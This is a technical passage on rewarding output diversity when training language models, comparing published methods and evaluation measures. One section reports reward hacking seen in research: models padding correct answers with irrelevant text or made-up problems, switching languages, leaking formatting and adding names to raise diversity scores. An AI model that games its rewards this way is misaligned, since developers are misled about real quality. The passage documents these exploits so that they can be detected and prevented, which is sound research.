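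A diversity bonus can lower accuracy even if only correct answers receive it. With a pass-or-fail reward, the total reward is correctness multiplied by 1 + μd, where d is the diversity of the outlines and μ is the weight of the bonus, and training maximises its expected value. Suppose one policy produces outlines with a diversity of 0.3 and answers correctly 90% of the time, while another produces outlines with a diversity of 0.6 and answers correctly 80% of the time. With μ = 0.3, the first policy's expected reward is 0.98 and the second's is 0.94. With μ = 0.7, they are 1.09 and 1.14, so training favours the second policy even though it gives more wrong answers.

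### Aiming for even sampling

GAPO sets a target instead of a weight. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, train a model to choose an item at random from a list of L valid items. A valid choice earns

1 − (f − 1/L)

where f is the item's share of the valid outputs in the set. An invalid choice earns −1. With eight items, a valid choice earns between 0.125, when every valid output is the same, and just under 1.125, when it is a rare one in a large set. Even the most repetitive valid answer beats an invalid one by more than a point, so the model can't gain by leaving the list.

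The training lists had 4 to 12 items. Anschel and colleagues tested the models on eight-item lists from ten unfamiliar categories, such as planets and musical instruments, asking for a choice 100 times per list. They measured how far the choices were from an even distribution using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Training reduced the divergence from 0.31 to 0.09 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.43 to 0.06 for a 32-billion-parameter one. It also made answers more varied when the question included no list. When asked 500 times for an item from a broad category, such as a city or a celebrity, the larger model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24.

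General abilities changed little. On samples of about 200 problems, the larger model's HumanEval score rose from 55.5% to 57.9%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 67.5% to 65.6%. Its GSM8K score fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict marking but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under lenient marking. The model was probably no worse at arithmetic but followed the required answer format less often.

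Across eight creative writing tasks, the average cosine distance between outputs rose from 0.20 to 0.41. Anschel and colleagues checked coherence by measuring accuracy on mathematics problems, which is a poor guide to the quality of the new stories and jokes.

Even sampling is the right goal when a user asks for a random planet, but it doesn't match a reference distribution that is uneven. With the 70–30 split between river and thief metaphors, GAPO pushes the model towards 50% each, which raises the model's cross-entropy from 0.61 to 0.69. GAPO also treats all valid answers as equally good, a limitation that Anschel and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't give a higher reward to the better of two metaphors.

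The target can also apply to quality. In *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) seek the highest-entropy distribution whose expected quality reaches a given minimum. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(λq), where q is the answer's quality and λ is just large enough to reach that minimum.

For the four answers with qualities of 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, a floor of 0.9 on average quality gives shares of about 54%, 39%, 5% and 2%. An even split between the two good answers would have an average quality of 0.95, but adding some bad answers raises entropy further, so the optimum lowers average quality all the way to the floor. A developer who sets a floor should therefore expect training to reduce average quality to that level.

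Pan and colleagues set the minimum average reward to that of the ordinary solution with a KL penalty, so in theory their method loses no quality. A version that also limits the KL divergence keeps the starting model's preferences but weakens them. At one setting, it reduces a 9:1 preference to 3:1 before taking quality into account.

In practice, they choose λ in advance instead of solving for it, so the developer again has to tune a weight. When the model generates its own training outputs, they remove the entropy-raising term for wrong outputs, which combines the floor with a threshold. In tests on Qwen and Llama models trained on existing preference pairs, both versions gave more varied answers than the ordinary method in every setting. But paraphrases count as different outputs under entropy, as they do under the KL divergence.

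### Why quality falls in some runs and rises in others

The results depend heavily on how clearly the quality reward separates good answers from bad ones. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best illustration with PPR-GDE, a method for role-playing chatbots. A judge compares each pair of outputs twice, with the order reversed the second time. An output that wins both times earns up to a fixed amount γ, with longer winners earning less, and the loser earns −γ. If the two verdicts disagree, the program drops the pair.

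The program then adds λ times a diversity score. This score is the output's distance from the centre of its group, rescaled so that the closest output gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. If all the distances are nearly equal, every output gets 0. A loser can therefore outscore a winner with the full reward only if λ exceeds 2γ.

Cao and colleagues replaced the comparisons with an ordinary score for each output and kept the diversity term. "Clusters" is the number of groups of similar answers. The other scores are a judge's ratings of a 3-billion-parameter model.

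| | Role style | Knowledge of the role | General answer quality | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and diversity | 4.99 | 4.93 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Comparisons only | 4.97 | 4.90 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary score and diversity | 4.22 | 4.32 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

With the ordinary score, the diversity term dominated training and the quality of the role-playing fell sharply, probably because a judge gives similar scores to most of the outputs in a set, while the rescaled diversity score nearly always spans the full range from 0 to 1. A weight that is harmless with one quality reward can therefore be too large for another. Before choosing λ, a developer should compare how much each term varies within a set.

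Cao and colleagues also varied λ. The number of clusters rose steadily with λ, exceeding GRPO's by more than 30% when λ was above 0.8, while the score for role style hardly changed. This is weak evidence that quality was preserved, because a score of 4.99 appears to be close to the maximum. The diversity term also reduced general answer quality from 2.81 to 2.60, a loss that the role-style score didn't capture and that Cao and colleagues describe as a real trade-off.

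The effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of variety. DQO's accuracy in mathematics may have held at high weights because the extra variety was mostly in wording. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that a 7-billion-parameter model used fewer approaches after training with DQO than with GRPO. Variety that requires riskier methods reduces accuracy, as in the HDPO example.

A moderate diversity penalty can raise a quality score that already rewards originality. On a creative writing benchmark, the smaller model was rated 905 when trained with Darling and 659 with GRPO, and the Darling model's biggest advantages over similarly rated models were in originality and avoiding clichés. A judge that values originality will probably favour a model that has learned to avoid its most common answer, even if the judge sees only one output at a time. This benefit does not extend to scores that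 measure only correctness.

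## How models raise measured diversity without useful variety

In an experiment on grade-school mathematics, Chen and colleagues combined DQO, their determinant-based diversity reward, with an automatic check of the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem correctly and then add irrelevant text. In one sample, it solved a problem about counting coins, marked 110 as its final answer, and went on to a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. Additions like this make the outputs less similar without giving the user another way to solve the problem.

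### Why a check on the final answer allows padding

The prompt requires the model to put its final answer after a marker, and the check compares only that answer with the known solution, so the rest of the text can't lower the quality reward. But the encoder embeds the whole response, so the extra text makes the response less similar to the others.

Suppose four correct solutions have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. If one adds an unrelated passage that contributes as much to its embedding as the solution does, its similarity to the others falls to 0.64. If all four add different unrelated passages of this kind, every similarity falls to 0.45. Padding an output this way, like rewording it, carries none of the risk of trying a new method.

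Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity term by the response's cosine similarity to the prompt, so that irrelevant text would score lower. The model switched to padding its responses with text that resembled the prompt. In one response, it correctly added up an office worker's lunch breaks, then made up a second problem about how long the same man walked his dog and answered that too.

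This fix failed partly because cosine similarity mostly detects a shared topic. A new problem about the same man still scores as similar to the prompt because it shares a name and much of its vocabulary. Multiplication is also a weak restriction, since a large gain in diversity can outweigh a loss of similarity. Suppose a plain solution in the example has a similarity of 0.8 to the prompt. Padding all four outputs with unrelated text lowers this to 0.57 but raises the diversity term, 1 − S, from 0.10 to 0.55, so the product rises from 0.08 to 0.31.

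The padding did not appear when Chen and colleagues used a reward model that scores the entire response, because irrelevant text then lowers the quality reward. They used this reward model for the DQO mathematics results in the previous section. They consider the need for such a model a limitation, since many reasoning tasks rely on answer checks, and they believe that rewarding only the outcome is inherently open to this kind of hacking. Cutting off each response after the marked answer would be simpler and would remove the extra problems, but the model could still put irrelevant text before the answer.

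### How other failures appear in samples and training curves

A model can raise measured diversity by writing off-topic or malformed text. *Forty Shades of Blue* tests a model trained on diversity alone. Sets of ten answers to the same prompt had an average Vendi score of 9.8, close to the maximum of 10. That is about three times the typical score for ten different ideas, which suggests that most of the answers ignore the question. In training curves, the diversity reward approaches its maximum while a whole-response quality score falls. If the quality reward only checks the answer, its curve can stay flat, as it would in the Gretchen's coins example, and someone has to read the samples to find the problem.

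*Excess length.* DIVER, introduced in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), rewards solutions for sharing few word sequences or equations with the rest of their set, which makes it especially open to padding. It measures shared word sequences with BLEU. If a solution has a BLEU score of 0.6 against others of the same length, its diversity is 0.4. Doubling its length with text that matches nothing in the others lowers BLEU to about 0.3 and raises diversity to 0.7. The equation measure is the share of a solution's equations that no other solution contains, so adding six irrelevant equations to a solution with four shared ones raises its score from 0 to 0.6. When a model pads this way, its solutions are long and rambling, and response length rises sharply during training while test accuracy falls.

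A model can raise measured diversity by switching languages, because an encoder trained mainly on English can give the same answer a very different embedding in another language. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that quality dropped in some runs without a penalty for mixing languages, and that the problem was severe with GLM-4-9B, an open model from China. Language switching is obvious in samples but easy to miss in the usual curves, because length can stay normal and a multilingual reward model may still give the answer a good score. Plotting the share of outputs in the prompt's language would show it directly.

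*Leaked formatting.* Outputs can also differ because they contain fragments that don't belong in an answer, such as web-page code, internal markers or labels from the training setup. These fragments are often short, so they may have little effect on the length curve. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos search for them with text patterns in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026). A developer could also plot the share of outputs that match such patterns during training.

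### Credit for correct answers only

Hu and colleagues limit DIVER's diversity bonus by capping the diversity score at 0.65, gradually reducing its weight from 0.1, and giving the bonus only to correct solutions. The bonus is therefore at most 0.065, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

Even such a small bonus can dominate training when all the solutions in a set are equally correct. Suppose all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong, seven have a diversity of 0.4, and a rambling one has a diversity of 0.6. If wrong solutions could earn the bonus, the rewards would be 0.04 and 0.06. GRPO's normalisation would then give the rambling solution an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct solution in a set of eight would get without a diversity bonus.

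Reducing the weight doesn't change this advantage. The cap helps more because all solutions with a diversity above 0.65 earn the same bonus. When every solution is wrong, withholding the bonus from wrong solutions removes the problem.

The experiments support giving the bonus only to correct solutions. Hu and colleagues compared giving it to correct solutions, wrong solutions, all solutions, and all solutions with a length penalty. When wrong solutions could earn the bonus, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. The length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor because the model was still learning from varied wrong answers. This comparison doesn't show how much the cap or the falling weight contributed.

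With all three restrictions, the best version of DIVER averaged 43.1% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO variant and 41.8% for the strongest other exploration method. A judge rating solutions on completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency ranked DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases. This is some evidence that the gains did not come with heavy padding.

However, the restriction to correct solutions would not exclude the padding that Chen and colleagues found, because those answers were correct. If all eight solutions are right, one with irrelevant text at the end can still get an advantage of +2.65. The restriction also does not prevent the rewording that Lee and colleagues found when they trained models with DIVER.

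Measuring diversity only over the first part of each response would remove the incentive to add text at the end. Hu and colleagues tried this with the first 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens, and the shorter limits clearly reduced performance. Using the full response worked best, probably because much of the useful variety comes later in a solution.

The bonus that Hu and colleagues use can change which policies are optimal. They present a theorem that it cannot, but the theorem does not hold for the reward they use. Over a complete response, the bonus adds up to the diversity of the finished text, so two correct solutions that used to receive the same reward can receive different ones, and a policy that was optimal before may no longer be. The theorem would hold only if the total bonus were the same for every finished response.

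### A quality gate and explicit penalties

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, gives each of the six outputs in a set a numbered role, such as "You are role 3". At test time, a user can include the roles to get varied answers or leave them out to get a single ordinary one.

An answer earns diversity credit only if a reward model's score for it reaches a threshold. To set this threshold, the program scores five answers from the starting model to the same prompt and computes

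threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. This excludes very bad answers but allows some that are worse than the starting model's average of 5. The reward also includes a quality term and penalizes answers that exceed 512 tokens, use the wrong language, or leak formatting or role labels.

In tests on Qwen3-8B, the gated reward outperformed a plain weighted sum of quality and diversity. The table shows average accuracy on seven general benchmarks and the mean cosine distance between answers to open-ended requests.

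| | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Diversity alone | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Weighted sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Weighted sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Weighted sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Gate and penalties | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

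At some weight between 1 and 10, the model stopped answering the questions when it had a role. A developer who tested it only without roles would have seen 64.5% accuracy, slightly above the untrained model's.

This matters for the main results, which come from longer training runs. For the open-ended requests, *Forty Shades of Blue* measures diversity with roles but uses accuracy without roles as the quality score. When the model could reason before answering, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 76.8% and the mean distance from 0.136 to 0.909. The Vendi score for ten answers was 9.0, almost as high as in the runs that collapsed. On NoveltyBench, which scores the quality of the varied answers themselves, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Much of this version's extra diversity is therefore probably not useful.

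The results without hidden reasoning are more convincing. Quality on NoveltyBench rose from 4.58 to 5.47 while the mean distance rose from 0.224 to 0.470. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. This count is good evidence of real variety because paraphrases can't raise it.

Other samples mix new content with decoration. When asked for a rum cocktail, the untrained model gave piña coladas and margaritas, even though a margarita normally contains tequila. The trained model gave a mojito and five cocktails with unusual names, some with elaborate framing such as a ghost-ship legend or an entry from a fictional library. The recipes add variety that a user might want, but the framing also increases the distance between the embeddings. In a chess example, two roles produced almost identical answers, and another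 produced a move for White when the user had asked for Black's reply.

The gate is also affected by the reward model's biases. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that its reward model tends to score long answers higher. After training, GLM-4-9B began adding unnecessary openings such as "As a model", and its NoveltyBench quality fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing the openings raised it to 3.30, so they explain only about 40% of the loss. A penalty that starts at 512 tokens can't prevent such openings in short answers. The language penalty also needed retuning for this model. Its weight was 0.1 for the other models, but for GLM-4-9B the paper gives it as 100 in one place and 10 in another.

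### Rewarding genre, tone, style and names

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos use a judge model instead of embeddings to measure diversity in the reward. They first continue pretraining a model on 18 million tokens of fiction and partly restore its ability to follow instructions. They then train it using GRPO with ten stories per prompt. The judge assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three tones and one of three styles, and lists the names in it. Stories receive a higher reward when the ten are spread evenly across these categories and share few names.

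For example, the most even split of ten stories among three tones is 4, 3 and 3. If eight are somber, one is humorous and one is neutral, each somber story scores 0.33 for tone and each of the others scores 0.67. Rewording a somber story doesn't change its tone score unless the judge labels it differently.

Each story also gets a quality score, the share of three checks it passes: following the prompt, containing no comments outside the story, and reaching an ending. A story must pass at least two checks to earn diversity credit. A story counts as malformed and gets −1 if it has fewer than 50 words, very repetitive vocabulary, or leaked internal markers or web-page code, or if the judge finds it incoherent or ungrammatical.

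Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced the diversity reward with embedding distance to test the choice of features. In the table, distance runs from 0 to 1, and the tone and style scores are averages of the rewards just described.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Distance | Tone | Style | Complete stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.125 | 0.345 | 0.291 | 72.6% |
| After fiction pretraining | 0.174 | 0.532 | 0.546 | 11.1% |
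| Then trained on embedding distance | 0.230 | 0.360 | 0.237 | 85.0% |
| Then trained on story features | 0.226 | 0.667 | 0.644 | 98.5% |

The two rewards produced almost the same embedding distance, but training on distance removed most of the variety in tone and style that the fiction had added. The comparison somewhat favours the new reward, because that model was trained partly on the tone and style scores.

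As an independent check, three people rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The new method scored 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for diversity, while DQO scored 4.01 and 2.82. DDPO, an earlier method that uses embedding distance when training on preferred and rejected answers, scored 1.79 and 2.95. DDPO had the highest automatically measured distance, 0.236, but only 1.7% of its stories were complete. The raters did not compare the two versions in the table, so their scores don't show how much replacing embedding distance helped on its own.

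Models can hack rewards based on readable features too. The original name reward depended on the average repetition per name, so a model could raise it by adding names. Suppose a story has three names, one of which appears in all ten stories while the other two appear only in this one. The story's average repetition is 1/3. If the model adds six new names, the average falls to 1/9, even though the repeated name is still there. In training, the number of different names in ten stories rose from 28 to 62.

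A penalty for an unusual number of names reduced the total only to 49. The final version instead caps the number of names in the average at the original model's typical count, so the repetition score in the example stays at 1/3. This kept the total at 26 and reduced repeated names from 4.7 to 1.5.

Training with two of the length penalties shortened the stories, the opposite of the length problem in DIVER. The average fell from 481 words for the original assistant to 366 with one penalty and 410 with the other, probably because a shorter story is more likely to reach its ending before the 700-token limit. A penalty proportional to the missing length kept the average at 484.

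The final reward can still be higher for an unfinished story than for a finished one. An unfinished story with a diversity score of 0.9 receives 1.57, while a finished one with a score of 0.5 receives 1.50. This rarely happened, but the share of stories that followed the prompt fell slightly, from 99.7% to 98.1%. The ten stories covered only about 3.4 of the nine genres on average, up from 1.9.

The reward doesn't measure plot either. A model could tell the same story as a somber fantasy and as a humorous science fiction tale, change all the names, and earn a high diversity score. Embedding distance, which the model did not train on, also rose. This suggests that the stories changed in other ways too, but new settings and vocabulary would also raise it. The judge's labels are also imperfect, matching human labels for genre, tone and style about 85% of the time on a sample of 100 stories.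 Because the same judge supplied the rewards in training, the model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as happened when Lee and colleagues used a judge as the reward in mathematics.

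## Checking whether diversity was bought with quality

Raising a model's sampling temperature makes its outputs more varied without any training, but usually lowers their quality. A model trained with a diversity penalty can therefore produce more varied outputs than before and still offer users nothing new. If its outputs are more varied but slightly worse, the developer has to check whether a higher temperature would have given the same result.

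### Comparing curves instead of points

Suppose the untrained model's outputs have a mean cosine distance of 0.20 and a quality score of 8.0 at temperature 1, 0.28 and 7.6 at temperature 1.2, and 0.36 and 6.5 at temperature 1.4. The trained model has a distance of 0.30 and a quality of 7.3 at temperature 1. Linear interpolation between the untrained model's results gives about the same distance and quality at a temperature of about 1.25, so raising the temperature would have worked as well as training. Comparing the models only at temperature 1 would miss this, because it would show only that the trained model's distance is 50% higher and its quality 0.7 points lower.

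The developer should therefore sample both models at several temperatures, plot quality against diversity, and compare quality at equal diversity. If the trained model has a distance of 0.24 and a quality of 8.1 at temperature 0.8, it beats the untrained model, which scores about 7.8 at that distance. A third curve, from a run with the same quality reward but no diversity penalty (λ = 0), separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the rest of the training. Quality and diversity must be measured on the same outputs. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, for example, accuracy measured without roles did not reveal a collapse that occurred when roles were used.

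Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell compared models this way in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), splits the KL penalty into a reward for entropy, with weight α, and a penalty on outputs that are unlikely under the starting model, with weight β. The ordinary KL penalty weights both equally. The ratio α/β acts like a temperature on whole answers instead of single tokens, so changing it never changes which answer is most likely.

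For example, suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the starting model gives both equally often. With β = 0.1, the ordinary optimum favours the popular answer by about a million to one. The odds fall to about a thousand to one at α/β = 2, and to four to one at α/β = 10, which matches the raters' ratio.

The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and another with SPL, then sampled 16 responses from each to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity as they raised the temperature for DPO and α/β for SPL. SPL gave the better trade-off in all nine plots. When they also tried DPO with sampling rules that discard improbable tokens, SPL beat every alternative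 in only six, so a comparison with temperature alone would have exaggerated its advantage.

The number of attempts matters too. On easy and medium mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best. On the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts each, SPL was 10% ahead of ordinary DPO and 4% ahead of DPO at a higher temperature.

Such a reversal can happen if, for example, one model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, while another solves them 70% and 3% of the time. With one attempt, the first model has the higher average, 46% against 37%. With 128 attempts, both almost always solve the easy problem, but the second is more likely to solve the hard one, so it averages 99% against the first model's 86%. A developer should therefore report results for several numbers of attempts and separate the problems by difficulty.

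### Measures that training did not use

The evaluation needs a different encoder from the one used in the reward, because training may have exploited that encoder's mistakes. Different encoders can still share a weakness, as they did in mathematics, so where the task allows it, a better check is to have a program or a judge count the different answers. The outputs being compared also need similar lengths, since *Diverse, not Short* (2025) found that common diversity measures and reward models score shorter outputs higher. Every model should generate the same number of outputs per prompt.

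Language models used as judges can be biased by the order in which they see the sets. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) asked a language model which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. It chose the second set 87% of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. They then had GPT-4o score each set five times on a scale of 1 to 5 and averaged the scores. The averages matched human preferences 80.6% of the time on a sample of well-written sets.

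Their tests of automatic measures are easy to copy. They took sets of four sentences and replaced some sentences with paraphrases, which should lower diversity. In other sets, they shuffled the words or asked for nonsense, which should not count as useful variety. Word-overlap measures often gave the shuffled and nonsense sets high diversity scores, while embedding measures were more reliable.

Embeddings did worse on the text that Slocum and colleagues sampled at high temperatures. As the text became less coherent, embedding distance kept rising, but a judge often rated the outputs as less diverse in content, form and perspective. The two results are compatible because shuffling a sentence keeps its vocabulary and topic, whereas high-temperature text can include unrelated words and fragments of code, which have very different embeddings.

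A judge's diversity rating often includes some judgment of quality. This makes it a poor replacement for an embedding measure but useful alongside one, because if embedding distance rises while the rating falls, the text may be bad. Whether this warning appears depends on what the judge is asked. When judges rated how much the responses disagreed logically, the ratings kept rising along with embedding distance.

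The developer also has to read samples, and random ones aren't enough, because a fault that affects 2% of outputs is absent from 30 random samples more than half the time. The most informative outputs are those least similar to the rest of their set, those with the lowest quality scores, and the longest and shortest. The most similar pairs are also worth reading, because they show whether the model still repeats itself.

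### Counting only valid outputs

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds the quality check into the diversity measure. Its *effective semantic diversity* is the number of different valid outputs divided by the total number of outputs, so an invalid output can't raise the score, however unusual it is. For example, if a model writes 32 programs, of which 20 run, and those 20 do eight different things, the score is 8/32 = 0.25.

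The 108 open-ended tasks are competition problems with the question removed and the description of the input kept. For example, a model might be told only that the input is a list of groups of four numbers, and it can write a program that computes anything from them. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same results on all the inputs, so renaming variables or rewriting a loop doesn't raise the diversity score.

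This changes the ranking of training methods. The table compares models after preference training (DPO or reinforcement learning) with models that had only supervised fine-tuning. Each number is an effect size (the difference between the two averages, in standard deviations), and a positive value means that the preference-trained models scored higher.

| Measure | All preference training | Reinforcement learning |
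|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | −1.86 | −2.29 |
| Variety of word sequences | −0.83 | −1.20 |
| Share of valid programs | +0.97 | +3.19 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +2.49 |
| Semantic diversity of valid programs alone | −1.31 | −3.12 |

Preference training reduces diversity as measured by embedding distance but increases effective semantic diversity, though the gain for DPO alone was not significant. The measures disagree because preference-trained models repeated themselves more among their valid programs (last row) but wrote so many more valid ones that the number of different valid programs still rose. Someone who generates 32 programs therefore gets more useful variety from a preference-trained model, while someone who collects ten working programs from each model probably gets less from the preference-trained one.

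For the last row, Shypula and colleagues compared valid programs in pairs, because the share of distinct outputs in a set falls as the set grows. If a model has five equally likely behaviours, on average 74% of the outputs in a set of four are distinct, but only 16% in a set of 32. The chance that two outputs differ is 80% for both set sizes.

Their pairwise formula for programs is reliable only when every program is valid, because it counts a valid program and a broken one as different. A set of two identical working programs and two broken ones would score 0.67, while a set of four identical working programs would score 0. For stories they use a better formula, which multiplies each pair's dissimilarity by both stories' quality scores, so a pair adds nothing if either story has a quality score of zero.

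The evidence from stories is weaker. Shypula and colleagues report that preference training raised effective diversity there too, but their raw scores don't show a gain for DPO. Across 12 matched comparisons, effective diversity averages 16.9 for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Without the adjustment for quality, diversity falls from 58.6 with supervised fine-tuning to 41.6 with DPO, so the adjustment removes DPO's apparent loss.

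The result also depends on the threshold. A program that ignores its input and returns an arbitrary number counts as valid here, and 32 such programs, each returning a different number, would get a perfect score. Repeating the calculation with stricter thresholds would show whether the extra variety comes from outputs that barely pass.

### Precision and recall

A threshold excludes bad outputs, but it can't show which good answers the model never gives. With reference answers, a developer can also measure how much the model misses. *Precision* is the share of the model's outputs that the reference distribution could have produced, and *recall* is the share of the reference distribution that the model can produce.

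Suppose 50% of reference metaphors compare time to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a weaver. The original model uses "river" in 90% of its outputs and "thief" in 10%. One training run produces model A, which uses "river" in 40% of its outputs, "thief" in 25% and "weaver" in 15%. Another run produces model B, which uses "river" in 72% and "thief" in 8%. The remaining 20% of outputs from both A and B are nonsense, and no two nonsense outputs are the same.

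| | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two outputs differ | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Chance that two outputs are valid and differ | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Precision | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Model A's diversity and recall both rise while its precision falls. It has learned a metaphor that the original model never produced, but a fifth of its outputs are nonsense. That may be acceptable if a person or a program will filter the outputs, but not if each user sees only one. Model B has lost just as much precision without learning any new metaphor, yet it scores well above the original on plain diversity.

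These definitions need an adjustment for language models, which give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so that recall would always be 100%. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, use a version that takes account of how often each answer occurs:

precision = Σ min(λp, q) and recall = Σ min(p, q/λ)

Here p and q are an answer's probabilities under the reference and the model, and λ sets how strict the comparison is. (It isn't the penalty weight.) With λ = 0.1, recall counts an answer in full if the model gives it at least a tenth as often as the reference does. With λ = 1, precision and recall both equal the overlap of the two distributions, which is 0.60 for the original model, 0.80 for A and 0.58 for B.

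Nobody knows these probabilities for stories, so Verine and colleagues estimate the strict versions from 2,000 samples from each source. They embed the texts and draw a region around each one that reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour from the same source. A generated story counts towards precision if it falls inside the region of a human story, and a human story counts towards recall if it falls inside the region of a generated one. Isolated gibberish has distant neighbours and therefore a large region, which may include human stories that are nothing like it, and this is another reason to read the outliers.

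### Why a higher temperature often fails

Temperature t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. When t is above 1, this makes unlikely tokens more common, whether they are good or bad, and at most points in a text nearly all of them are bad. Verine and colleagues estimate that even at the least predictable point of a typical answer, 90% of the probability lies on about 0.03% of the vocabulary for programming problems and 4% for stories.

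Suppose 20 of 32,000 tokens are acceptable at each point, and at temperature 1 the model splits 99% of the probability evenly among them and 1% evenly among the rest. The acceptable tokens' total probability falls to 93% at a temperature of 1.2, 65% at 1.5 and 20% at 2. Because errors accumulate, the chance that a 20-token answer contains no unacceptable token falls from 82% at temperature 1 to 24% at 1.2.

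Verine and colleagues prove that neither precision nor recall at λ = 1 can exceed the share of all possible texts that the reference could produce, multiplied by exp(ZL/t), where Z is the largest gap between the model's raw token scores, L is the length in tokens and t is the temperature. As the temperature rises, the exponential factor shrinks towards 1, so the limit falls towards the share itself, which is tiny.

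Raising the temperature can increase recall at first, because it brings out good answers that the model gives too rarely. In a test with multiplication problems, recall rose and then fell to zero. On stories and competition programming, recall hardly rose before it fell. Lowering the temperature nearly always improved precision and reduced recall. Verine and colleagues conclude that a model should learn broad coverage in training, so that a lower temperature can restore precision afterwards.

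Their losses are weighted versions of cross-entropy. One, c-Div, gives more weight to reference tokens that have low probability under the model. At the setting they used most, a token with a probability of 0.01 counts about six times as much as one with a probability of 0.9. Another, λ-PR, gives no weight to tokens whose probability is already high enough. The table shows λ-PR's results on stories, and each row uses the same temperature for both losses.

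| Model | Cross-entropy: precision | Recall | λ-PR: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-1B | 81.4% | 8.9% | 81.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.4% | 8.1% | 59.9% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% | 4.4% | 57.1% | 26.9% |

Only the smallest model gained recall without losing precision. For the other two, we again need a curve, not just these points, to tell whether the trade-off improved. On Olmo-1B, Verine and colleagues varied the temperature and found that their losses reached higher recall than cross-entropy at the same precision. They also found the new losses less stable in training.

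Their results on short programming problems need more caution. They define precision as pass@1 and recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, so recall can rise simply because single attempts get worse. With λ-PR, Olmo-1B's recall rose from 36.6% to 48.1%, but pass@1 fell from 42.0% to 6.4%. Their sum, pass@100, fell from 78.6% to 54.5%, so the model solved fewer problems even with 100 attempts. With Llama-3.1-8B, c-Div produced a real gain, since pass@100 rose from 47.8% to 51.6% while pass@1 fell only from 8.8% to 8.2%.

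### Symptoms, causes and tests

Most warning signs have at least two explanations, and one of them is often harmless. The table lists a test that separates them.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity rises and quality falls | The same trade-off that temperature offers, or a better one | Vary both models' temperatures and compare quality at equal diversity |
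| Distance rises with the training encoder but not with another | The model exploited the encoder, or the second encoder misses a real difference | Count different answers or methods with a program or a judge |
| Embedding distance rises but a judge's diversity rating falls | Broken or off-topic text, or new wording for the same ideas | Check the share of valid outputs, which falls only in the first case |
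| Diversity rises and length changes | An effect of length on the encoder, padding, or new content | Compare outputs of similar length, then read the longest |
| Diversity falls after preference training | Fewer ideas, or fewer invalid outputs | Count different valid outputs in sets of equal size |
| The gap between pass@1 and pass@100 widens | More useful variety, or worse single attempts | Look at pass@100 itself |
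| Pass@100 rises but pass@1 does not | More methods per problem, or success moved from easy problems to hard ones | Compare success rates by difficulty and count the methods in correct answers |
| Diversity rises and so does cross-entropy on reference text | Nonsense, or good answers in the wrong proportions | Measure precision, which falls only in the first case |
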